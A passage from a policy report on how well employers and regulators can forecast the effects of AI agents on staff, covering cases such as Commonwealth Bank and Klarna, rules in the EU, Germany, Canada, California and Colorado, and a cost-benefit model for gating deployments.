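The list of 8,356 generated scenarios also has gaps. La Malfa and colleagues added 222 real incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a test of AI agents, and some of these fell into a new category, geopolitical and security risks, that included none of the generated scenarios. An employer could start from the scenarios for its own jobs, add incidents from similar firms, and ask a panel to estimate the chance of each harm by a fixed date.

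### Predicting what happens to a whole organisation

The travel company Trip.com is piloting flexible personal leave from May 2026 to April 2027. The Social Science Prediction Platform is collecting forecasts for the study, which will measure how many staff use the policy and how it affects productivity. The results will allow a test of expert forecasts for a single employer. The platform has also collected forecasts about office days for remote workers in Turkey. Both policies change how a firm runs, so they resemble an AI rollout more than key-pressing does, but neither involves AI, and the Trip.com pilot can't produce full results until it ends.

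Forecasting an organisation's headcount or turnover a year ahead differs from forecasting the result of a trial because the market and other conditions can change in the meantime. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts* reports two tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams, in which social scientists predicted social trends month by month for a year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject and used simple models and past data. An employer forecasting staff numbers should therefore start from its own past turnover and hiring, and depart from them only for a good reason.

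The closest evidence on using language models to simulate employees concerns small groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, discussed as equals or advised a leader. The simulated groups, run mainly on GPT-4o, responded in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The human experiments were published in 2022, so their results may also have been in the model's training data. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which treatments to test on people.

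No published study has scored simulated employees on any outcome for a whole firm, so they remain a proposal. Vaid and Whillans themselves see the simulation as a way for a firm to discard weak plans before it pilots the rest with its staff.

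## How an agent's effects change after deployment

Employers already act on forecasts of how AI will change their staffing needs. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because a new call-triage voice bot had cut incoming calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, using information from its members, and complained to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, according to ITPro. The bank then conceded that calls had risen, and managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank kept the jobs after a three-week review, as Crozier (2025) reports in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It apologised to the staff and told Information Age that its first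 assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

The forecast looks weak even if the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week is right. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. If a call takes ten minutes including the notes, the calls add up to about 330 hours of work a week, enough for nine full-time staff. The 45 may have done much besides answering calls, but if not, the cut was about five times too large for the saving.

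### Forecasts that held and forecasts that failed

The Swedish payments company Klarna made several forecasts at once, with different outcomes. In early 2024 it launched a support assistant built on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI published the first month's results and Klarna's estimate of the effect on profit, and Finextra reports that the chief executive aimed to shrink the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000. The later figures in the table come from CXM (2025), Fintech Takes, Fortune (2025) and Computer Weekly.

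| What Klarna reported or expected in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| The assistant does the work of 700 agents | 853 agents by autumn 2025, with about $60 million saved |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | Service and operations costs fell by $37 million that year |
| Customers as satisfied as with human agents | In May 2025 the chief executive admitted to "lower quality" |
| A workforce of 2,000 | Below 3,000 by late 2025 |

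Klarna's assistant took on more work over time. The profit forecast also looks accurate, but service and operations costs had already fallen by $47 million the previous year, before the assistant existed, so the match is weak evidence of the assistant's effect on profit. The assistant fell short on quality, which an auditor who checked only the volume of work would have missed.

Press accounts of Klarna's "reversal" can overstate it. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries in 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance support agents for its outsourcing division. In September 2025, Klarna had just over two dozen vacancies, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

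Ford had a similar disappointment in manufacturing. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools for quality control had performed below expectations. A Ford vice president quoted in *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) admitted wrongly assuming that AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Ford still credits AI with part of its recent quality gains. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers often overlook work outside the job description, such as sensing people's moods and building trust in a team. A forecast based on a list of official tasks would also miss this work.

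Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that at Salesforce, a business software company, a 231-day software migration took 13 days with Anthropic's Claude Code. That is about 18 times faster, but the company's chief executive puts the overall productivity gain at 30%. These figures come from Salesforce, which had good reason to publicise them.

Publicised cases like these are not a random sample. FAI's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the role of AI in job cuts. Reversals are also easy to hide. Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026) reports that Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs, using offshore or lower-paid staff. The Australian case came to light because a union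 contested the numbers.

Surveys that ask many firms the same questions give a better idea of the typical forecasting error. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports what service firms in and around New York expected over the next six months. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports what firms said a year later they had done in the previous six months.

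| Service firms | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 44% | 61% |
| Lay off staff because of AI | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer people because of AI | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Retrain staff because of AI | nearly 50% | just over 33% |

Apart from the first row, the reported percentages are shares of firms that use AI. The two six-month periods don't overlap, so the survey would miss a firm that laid people off in the autumn of 2025. But the forecast of layoffs was also too high the year before, when about 13% expected them and 1% later reported them. Employers seem to overestimate how soon AI will eliminate jobs, which fits Gupta and Kumar's remark that economists' forecasts of automation have been "directionally right but temporally wrong".

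Employers may also overestimate their own results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that executives perceive larger productivity gains than their firms can measure, probably because revenue takes time to arrive. Executives and employees also disagree about AI's future effect on jobs. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect a rise of 0.5%.

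### Why an accurate forecast goes out of date

Commonwealth Bank's forecast proved wrong within weeks. Other forecasts can be accurate at first but wrong a year later, because the agent and the work around it keep changing.

The supplier may replace the model after deployment. In METR's first developer trial, AI tools slowed developers down by 19%. In the second, returning developers had newer tools and saved an estimated 18% of their time, though this estimate is weak because the trial lost its control group. A firm that had used the first result to forecast the next year could have predicted a slowdown when the tools were saving time.

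The model is also only one part of an agent. Salman and colleagues argue that the software around the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and computing budget jointly determine the result. They gave two complete agent systems the same 100 tasks. One fully completed 31% and the other 25%, a gap that chance could explain. On a subset of tasks they measured in more detail, one system typically took about three times as long as the other. An assessor who looked only at completion rates would have missed most of the difference.

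Users can also give an agent new abilities after approval, for example by writing a skill file, a set of instructions that teaches the agent a particular job. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) draws on 3.8 million such files, gathered in July 2026 from 282,200 public software repositories. Removing duplicates, unusable files and files unrelated to work left about 888,000. Most contributors are technically skilled early adopters, and a published file doesn't prove that any employer uses it. Still, the number of files suggests that an agent can easily gain abilities that its assessment didn't list.

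New permissions can make an agent's mistakes more harmful even if they don't become more frequent. Suppose the support firm's agent handles 300 refund requests a day and misjudges 1% of them. If it can only recommend refunds, staff have three bad recommendations a day to catch. Once it can issue refunds itself, the firm makes three wrong payments a day. The error rate in the assessment is still correct, but the description of the harm is out of date.

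Workers also change what they do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, increasingly hand over whole tasks, run several at once and reuse set workflows. Their own effort shifts towards supervising the agents and combining the results. OpenAI's staff use Codex for software engineering but also for recruiting, sales, planning and data analysis. The study acknowledges that OpenAI isn't a typical employer, but another employer could win approval for a coding tool and find a year later that its recruiters were using it to deal with job applicants.

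Existing chatbot use is a poor guide to where agents will spread. Lee and colleagues compared the skill files with the tasks in O*NET, and found that the closest-matching occupations lined up better with measures of what AI can technically do than with records of chatbot use. The pattern did not hold in occupations that require a master's degree or more, where the better-paid ones had fewer matching skills. Lee and colleagues can't yet tell whether that work is hard to write down in advance or those professionals have more freedom to decide.

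As people run more agents, they have less time to check each one. Gupta and Kumar imagine one person reviewing the work of fifty bookkeeping agents, which leaves nine minutes per agent in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. A pilot in which each worker supervises one agent would be a poor guide to how many errors that reviewer would catch. It is also hard to predict whether people will check more or less strictly after deployment. Reviewers at the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied wrote more comments once agents arrived, while Alibaba's supervisors wrote fewer messages after taking over frustrated customers' chats.

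Workers may also do more of the tasks that the agent speeds up. So, as Salman and colleagues note, large time savings on the tasks a study observes need not produce equally large gains in value. If an agent halves the time to write a weekly report and the team starts writing two, the measured saving per report is real, but the team spends as much time on reports as before.

Managers then redesign jobs around the agent. Gupta and Kumar argue that if an agent can do most of a role, the employer has a reason to abolish it and staff a small team for exceptions, rather than give people the leftover tasks. Surveys so far show milder changes. Among AI-using service firms in the New York Fed's survey, about eight retrained staff for every one that laid people off, and 13% had hired more people because of AI. But in the typical firm only 17% of workers used AI, and three-quarters of service firms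 called their investment minimal to modest, so most haven't yet had much to redesign. Baslandze and colleagues already see routine clerical roles declining while relative demand for skilled technical staff rises.

Finally, a firm may replace one agent with several. Studies that Salman and colleagues cite found that teams of agents fail through poor coordination as well as poor answers, and that the software linking agents affects their speed, planning accuracy and coordination. Suppose one agent reads a complaint, a second decides on the refund and a third updates the order. If each is right 95% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the chain is right about 86% of the time (0.95³). If the firm adds a fourth agent that catches and fixes half the errors without adding any, accuracy rises to about 93%. The first three agents are equally accurate in both cases, but the result depends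 on how the firm connects them. A pilot of one agent therefore can't show how accurate the chain will be.

### Evaluation time and release time

If a firm replaces the model before its pilot ends, a forecast based on that pilot won't describe the agent the firm will run. Claude Opus 4.5's successor came out about 11 weeks after it. The table compares that gap with the length of various assessments and trials.

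| | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's trial of its support agent | 2½ |
| Commonwealth Bank's review of 45 jobs | 3 |
| EU privacy regulator's deadline for a prior consultation | 8, or 14 if complex |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor** | **11** |
| Counts's study of office workers | 20 |
| Trip.com's pilot of flexible leave | 52 |

Suppose a new model comes out every *T* weeks, and a firm starts a *D*-week evaluation of the newest one at a random point in that cycle. The chance that a newer model comes out before the evaluation ends is *D*/*T*, or 100% if *D* is at least *T*. If *T* is 11, that chance is 22% for a trial as short as Alibaba's and 82% for three weeks of assessment followed by a six-week pilot. If a regulator then takes eight weeks to reply, one new model is certain to come out before the reply, and there is a 55% chance of a second.

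A single gap at one company is weak evidence for a general rate. But even if the gap were twice as long, the nine-week evaluation would have a 41% chance of being overtaken, and the 17-week one a 77% chance.

The improvements can be large. Opus 4.5's successor could handle software tasks more than twice as long, though that estimate is very uncertain. METR's participants worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. A firm that had piloted Opus 4.6 would have badly underestimated the time saved with Claude Fable 5, at least on that task.

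A cancer drug can spend three and a half years in England's Cancer Drugs Fund while researchers collect data, and the drug stays the same throughout. An AI agent can change during its use. An employer can keep the model fixed too, by staying with the version it tested for as long as the supplier offers it. But it would miss later improvements, and might have to explain to staff why their tools are worse than the ones they use at home.

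### What the set-up fixes and what managers decide

Some effects come from how the firm configures the agent and last as long as the configuration does. If the support firm logs every chat that a worker takes over, managers will be able to use the logs to monitor staff from the first day, and the logging will continue when the model is replaced. An assessor can predict this with near certainty without a pilot. How managers will use the logs is a separate and much less certain forecast.

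A firm may also be able to forecast error types on a fixed task if it keeps the test and repeats it. It could save 1,000 past refund requests with known correct answers and run the agent on them whenever the model, instructions or tools change. If the old model gets 20 wrong and the new one 40, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. With only 200 requests, the same doubling, from four errors to eight, could easily be chance. The test wouldn't cover kinds of request that customers start making later, so the firm would have to add those.

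Headcount, skills and workload depend on decisions that managers haven't yet made. IBM's personnel agent answers 94% of queries, according to Illingworth, and IBM is tripling its graduate hiring. Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of customer enquiries, and Klarna stopped replacing people who left. An assessor who knew only how much work each system could take over would have had little chance of forecasting both outcomes. Managers can also turn the time an agent saves into longer breaks or higher targets. Whether support staff lose skill depends partly on whether the firm still gives them complete cases to handle.

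A defender of advance assessment can reply that an employer can commit to these decisions, as well as to avoiding redundancies, instead of predicting them. It could promise that nobody will supervise more than three agents, or that every support worker will handle chats without the agent one day a week. An inspector could check either promise against the rota, and neither goes out of date when the supplier releases a new model.

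Klarna's record partly supports this reply. Fortune (2024) reports that Klarna's workforce had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. Anyone who knew that policy and the usual rate of departures could have made a reasonable forecast without knowing anything about the AI. For example, a company that loses 20% of its staff each year and hires nobody will shrink from 3,800 to 2,000 in just under three years.

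The same company also made a promise that is too vague to check. In December 2024 its chief executive said that employees would receive some of the gains from AI through faster pay rises. "Some" could mean almost any amount, so an auditor would have trouble showing that the company had broken the promise.

Even a precise commitment does not guarantee its intended effect. A firm can commit to one day a week without the agent, but that may be too little to preserve a skill. Staffing decisions also do not determine how often the agent will make mistakes or how angry customers will react to it, so those effects still need a forecast or a test.

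A commitment is also stronger when breaking it costs more. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises workers asked back after AI job cuts to seek a one-year renewable contract, with a buyout if the job ends sooner. If the buyout is worth six months' pay, an employer that overestimates its AI again and ends the job early will owe the worker that amount, and the worker won't need to prove that the forecast was wrong.

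## Rules that already require an assessment before workplace AI is used

Most employers can still deploy an AI agent without showing anyone a forecast of how it will affect their staff. Five sets of rules come closest to requiring one: the EU AI Act, Germany's law on works councils, a directive for Canadian federal departments, California's privacy regulations and a new Colorado statute. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems, and Colorado dropped its assessment requirement before it took effect.

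The support firm's chat agent could change how many staff the firm needs and what they do all day, while the plan to rank staff from its logs could affect who gets promoted or disciplined. Four of the five sets of rules are aimed at projects like the ranking and usually would not cover the agent.

### The EU, California and Colorado

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to choose among job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate workers. Under Article 26, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before the first use, covering who is likely to be affected, what harms they risk, who will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must send the results to the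 regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval.

For workplace AI, Article 27 binds only public bodies and private firms that provide public services. The Act would therefore not require the support firm to assess the ranking's effects, though the firm would still have to tell its staff about the ranking.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act. The duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

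The new date also creates an exemption. Systems already in use by then fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private firm that starts using AI to rank its staff in November 2027 might never have to tell them about it under this Act. Regulators would have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change, and because suppliers release models every few months, that decision could settle most cases.

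California's rules reach more private employers. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including employment decisions (Skadden, 2025). The business must assess the risks, notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The risk assessment rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and the automated decision rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). By April 2028 businesses must send the agency a summary of their assessments and a statement that they completed them. Argento, Gordon and Ray, in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, call the requirements the most stringent in the United States, but note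 that they generally cover only medium-sized and large for-profit employers.

A Californian assessor mainly has to weigh effects on privacy. Under the state's privacy statute, the goal is to restrict or prohibit uses of personal data whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits, and the business does the weighing itself. A firm could conclude that the benefits of ranking its staff outweigh the privacy risks and carry on, unless the agency later takes enforcement action.

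In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that would have required employers to assess the impact of high-risk AI. It will never take effect, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement removes the impact assessments, among other duties (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It starts on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

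The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies on notice and appeal instead of prediction. An employer must tell people when AI will materially influence a decision about their job or pay. If the decision goes against them, the employer must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Developers must also tell their customers about updates likely to change a system's results. This duty addresses one cause of outdated forecasts, since an employer can't reassess a system without knowing that it has changed.

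The bill excludes routine customer service triage and workflow management unless they materially influence decisions about jobs or other protected matters. It also generally excludes systems that only answer customers' questions. The support firm's ranking would probably be covered if it affected pay, but its chat agent would not.

### What a German works council can block

In German workplaces with at least five permanent employees, staff may elect a works council to represent them, though many small workplaces don't have one. The Works Constitution Act gives these councils the strongest powers in any of the five systems. Under section 90, an employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures. The employer and council must then discuss how the plans would affect staff, particularly the nature of their work and its demands on them. The council can bring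 in an outside expert to evaluate the AI.

Section 90 gives the council a right to be consulted, but under section 87 an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair.

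A German works council could hold up the support firm's agent as well as the ranking because of the firm's chat logs. Its veto would rest on the logs, not on the threat to jobs. The firm can't dispute that the logs exist, so neither side needs an accurate forecast to establish that the veto applies. A council worried about redundancies could still bargain for a staffing commitment in return for agreeing to the logs.

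The veto does not apply if the employer can't see the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own accounts. The company had no access to those accounts, so it could not use them to monitor staff.

Section 97 gives the council a say over training if an employer's plans will leave workers without the skills their changed jobs need. Sections 111 and 112 require larger companies to negotiate with the council over major changes, including mass job cuts and fundamentally new working methods. The conciliation committee can then impose compensation for the workers who lose out, but it can't forbid the change.

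### Rights and privacy, but rarely jobs

| Rule | What triggers it | Who writes the assessment | Effects to predict | Who can stop the deployment beforehand | Later comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | A public body or provider of public services uses high-risk AI | The organisation using it | Harm to fundamental rights | Nobody outside the organisation | Not required |
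| German Works Constitution Act (in force) | Plans to use AI in work, technology that can monitor staff, or major changes | Nobody, but the employer must discuss its plans | Effects on work, the demands on staff, skills and jobs | The works council or conciliation committee, if the system can monitor staff | Not required |
| Canadian directive (in force) | A federal department uses a system to make or support decisions about people | The department | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment | Senior officials or ministers, for high-impact systems | Partial: departments report on effectiveness |
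| California regulations (in force, with more duties from January 2027) | Technology replaces human judgment in employment and other significant decisions | The business | Mainly risks to privacy | The business itself | Not required |
| Colorado statute (from January 2027) | AI materially influences a decision about a job or pay | Nobody | None | Nobody | Not required |

Only the German law directly requires employers to consider staffing, workload and skills, and it requires a discussion, not a written prediction. The others mostly protect individuals from unfair or intrusive decisions. That is a reasonable aim, and discrimination in hiring may well be easier to test for in advance than a change in headcount. But an employer could comply with all four without estimating how many people it will need next year.

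The EU has one rule on skills that already applies. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments clarify that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The rule covers the skills people need to use AI but not those they may lose by relying on it.

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The bill would not require a forecast, and nobody could use it to stop a deployment, but it would give auditors the records of outcomes they need to score other people's forecasts. Its main weakness is that employers would decide which job losses to attribute to AI.

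### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's rules are the clearest about how an assessment leads to a decision. Before a department uses an automated decision system, it must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this requirement covers systems that make or assist decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests, including those of federal employees. Software that screens résumés is covered even if an official makes the final choice. Pilots whose results affect real people are also covered, so a department must assess such a system before it can collect evidence from using it.

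Officials answer 65 questions about risk, and each answer adds points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department has consulted people and reduced the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score as a percentage of 169 sets the impact level. The table shows some requirements for each level under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before amendments in June 2025.

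| Level | Share of maximum score | Must a person make the final decision? | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | No | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | No | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | Yes | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Yes | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion | The Treasury Board |

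A system at Level II or above needs a review by at least one outside expert, or two at the highest level, unless the department publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Only systems at Levels III and IV need approval before use, from either the deputy head, who is the department's most senior official, or the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Suppose a department wants to use AI to shortlist job applicants, and its answers add up to 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the system also earns at least 62 of the 77 points for reducing risks (just over 80%), its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The deputy head then no longer has to approve the system, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

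In Canada, mitigation can take at most 15% off a system's risk score, so a system with the maximum score would still be at Level IV. This cap is a good feature. In impact statements for US metal mines, enough promised remedies could turn a forecast of pollution into a forecast of clean water.

A much worse feature is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. The 20 questions on impact have an average maximum score of 2.6 points. If the officials in the example didn't know the answers to five of them, and so scored 13 points fewer, their system would drop to Level II without any mitigation. A department that has investigated a system's effects thoroughly can therefore end up with a higher score than one that hasn't. Officials complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, so they can fill in the gaps, but the scoring gives them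 little reason to.

Later events could not prove a score of 45% wrong, just as they could not disprove a privacy rating of "unlikely". An auditor could test whether systems at higher levels cause more complaints or more overturned decisions than those at lower levels, but the result would be hard to interpret because higher levels come with stronger safeguards. If Level III systems caused no more harm than Level I systems, either the scores were uninformative or the safeguards had worked.

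Departments must also say what performance they expect from the system and later publish information on how well it meets the programme's objectives. This is the closest any of the five regulatory systems comes to an audit. A department that predicted "decisions within ten days" could be held to that forecast, though the directive doesn't require anyone to compare the forecast with the published results.

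The questionnaire has no risk area for staffing, workload or skills, and the directive does not cover many of the tools most likely to affect them. The guide on scope excludes repetitive clerical checks and document drafting. A department could therefore use AI for most of a clerical team's work without completing an assessment, as long as the AI played no part in decisions about people.

Replacing the model requires a new assessment if it significantly upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, but retraining that barely changes them does not. This rule suits AI agents better than a one-time approval would, though a department that adopted every major model release would have to reassess its agent several times a year.

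### What the assessments have changed

There is little evidence on whether these assessments work. Article 27 does not apply yet, Colorado's requirement never took effect, and Californian businesses have until April 2028 to submit their first summaries. Canada's directive has applied to new systems since April 2020, so it should offer the best evidence.

One published example is a machine-learning tool that helps manage work on employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review. The tool affected how officers worked, since according to the results the workload process changed to give priority to active claims. But the level depends mainly on how the tool could affect claimants.

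Results from different years are also hard to compare, because an earlier version of the questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and its scores are on a different scale.

During a 2022 review of the directive, participants familiar with the system told the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to strengthen oversight, improve the quality of the assessments, make them easier to find, and check whether the existing requirements worked. They also wanted a public register of automated decision systems. By November 2025, the government had published an early version of a wider AI register. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from sources that included the assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The assessments alone would not have been enough, since much government AI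 falls outside the directive.

The same page lists the directive's reviews and amendments since 2019 but no system that an assessment changed or stopped. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a list of policy milestones might leave them out. The publication rule also hides such cases, because departments don't have to publish any assessment except the final one, which they complete before launch. If the first assessment led officials to abandon a system, the public would see nothing, and if it led them to redesign the system, the public would see only the new design. Publishing both assessments would show how often the first one changed anything.

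## How accurate a forecast must be to justify a gate

Whether a gate such as Canada's does more good than harm depends on how often the assessors are right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A gate changes the outcome only for the deployments it blocks. Blocking a harmful one avoids a net loss, *H*, and blocking a harmless one gives up a net gain, *B*. Every proposal also costs *C* in assessment and delay. If *p* is the base rate and *Se* the sensitivity, the regulator rightly stops a share *p*·*Se* of all proposals. If *Sp* is the specificity, it wrongly stops a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*). Compared with letting everything through, the average value of the gate per proposal is

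V = *p*·*Se*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·(1 − *Sp*)·*B* − *C*

In an invented example, one proposal in ten is harmful (*p* = 0.1), *H* is €10 million, *B* is €2 million and *C* is €0.1 million. The table compares a fairly good forecast with one no better than chance, which flags 30% of harmful proposals and 30% of harmless ones.

| Per 100 proposals | Fairly good forecast (*Se* 0.6, *Sp* 0.8) | Chance (*Se* 0.3, *Sp* 0.7) |
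|---|---|---|
| Harmful deployments blocked | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Harmless deployments blocked | 18 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Losses avoided | 60 | 30 |
| Gains given up | 36 | 54 |
| Assessment and delay | 10 | 10 |
| Net value | +14 | −34 |
| Value per proposal (V) | +0.14 | −0.34 |

Three-quarters of the projects blocked using the fairly good forecast would have been harmless, but the gate is still worth having because a harmful deployment costs five times as much as a harmless one earns.

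The result is sensitive to the base rate. With the fairly good forecast, V is zero when 6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) − 0.1 = 0, or at a base rate of about 7.8%. If only one proposal in 20 were harmful, the same gate would lose 0.18 million per proposal.

### When a weak forecast is good enough

A larger *H* makes a weaker forecast worth using. The table adds a weak forecast that flags 40% of harmful proposals and 30% of harmless ones. The last column shows the value of refusing every proposal without assessing any. All values are in millions of euros per proposal.

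| Loss from a harmful deployment (*H*) | Fairly good forecast | Weak forecast | Chance | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.14 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.80 |
| 18 | +0.62 | +0.08 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 30 | +1.34 | +0.56 | +0.26 | +1.20 |
| 50 | +2.54 | +1.36 | +0.86 | +3.20 |

At a loss of 18 million, the weak forecast is worth using. At 30 million even the chance forecast produces a gain, but only because the average proposal does more harm than good at that loss, and refusing everything would gain far more. A forecast with no information never justifies a gate, because the regulator would always do better to let everything through or to refuse everything. The weak forecast is better than both of those policies only if *H* is between 16 million and about 19 million, while the fairly good one is better than both from about 8 million to 33 million.

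Gating on a weak forecast can also be worthwhile when harms are rare, if they are severe enough. If one proposal in 100 is harmful and each harmful one costs 200 million, gating on the weak forecast gains 0.11 million per proposal, while refusing every proposal gains 0.02 million.

A regulator should also block projects at a lower stated risk when the possible harm is severe. Blocking a project with a chance *q* of being harmful avoids an average loss of *q*·*H* and gives up an average gain of (1 − *q*)·*B*, so it is worthwhile if *q* is above *B*/(*B* + *H*). That threshold is 17% when *H* is 10 million and 1% when it is 200 million. However, a 1% threshold relies on forecasters being able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and checking that they can would take about 20,000 deployments by the standard that Van Calster and colleagues cite.

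*H* also depends on how easily a firm can undo the harm. Suppose a harmful agent would cost 10 million spread evenly over two years, but the firm switches it off after three months. The loss is then only 1.25 million, and using a gate loses the firm about 0.4 million per proposal even with the fairly good forecast. If the firm has already dismissed its experienced staff, switching off the agent won't undo much of the harm.

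### Which inputs anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published any of these inputs for workplace AI in the form the formula needs, though partial evidence exists for most of them.

| Input | Closest evidence | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | 4% of AI-using service firms around New York reported AI layoffs over six months | Layoffs are only one kind of harm, and some deployments that cause them may still be beneficial overall |
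| Sensitivity and specificity (*Se*, *Sp*) | None | No one has followed up a set of workplace assessments |
| Loss avoided (*H*) | Single cases, such as the 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank | Publicised cases aren't typical, and few come with a cost |
| Gain given up (*B*) | Trials such as Alibaba's, where service was 3.2% faster | Time saved is not the same as net gain |
| Assessment and delay (*C*) | EU privacy regulators' deadline of 8 to 14 weeks | It covers only part of the wait and none of the paperwork |

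Firms measure gains more often than losses. A regulator using the formula would therefore have some evidence of the gains lost by refusing a system, but mostly guesses about the harms prevented. If it counted unmeasured harms as zero, it would approve too many systems.

Sensitivity and specificity are the hardest inputs to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which concerns the most capable models, explains that it is still hard to link test results to real-world harm. Real tasks often have unclear goals and outcomes that are difficult to measure, and most tests examine one model in isolation.

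The US metal mines give a rough idea of what different levels of accuracy would be worth. With the other values in the example, a gate based on the official forecasts, which caught one of the 15 polluting mines, would lose 0.03 million per proposal even if they had raised no false alarms. A gate based on the two-item checklist, which caught 11 and wrongly flagged two of the ten clean mines, would gain 0.27 million. The checklist benefited somewhat from hindsight, but a regulator may well do better with a few facts that the applicant can't dispute than with the applicant's own long forecast.

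### Benefits that don't depend on prediction

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a firm that has to write an assessment may drop a harmful plan before submitting it. If firms drop a share *d* of their harmful plans for this reason, the requirement is worth roughly *d*·*p*·*H* − *C* per plan, even if the regulator can't block anything. In the example, this is positive if firms drop more than about one harmful plan in ten, and it is about 0.4 million if they drop half. Letting the regulator also block projects based on forecasts no better than chance would reduce the value to about zero.

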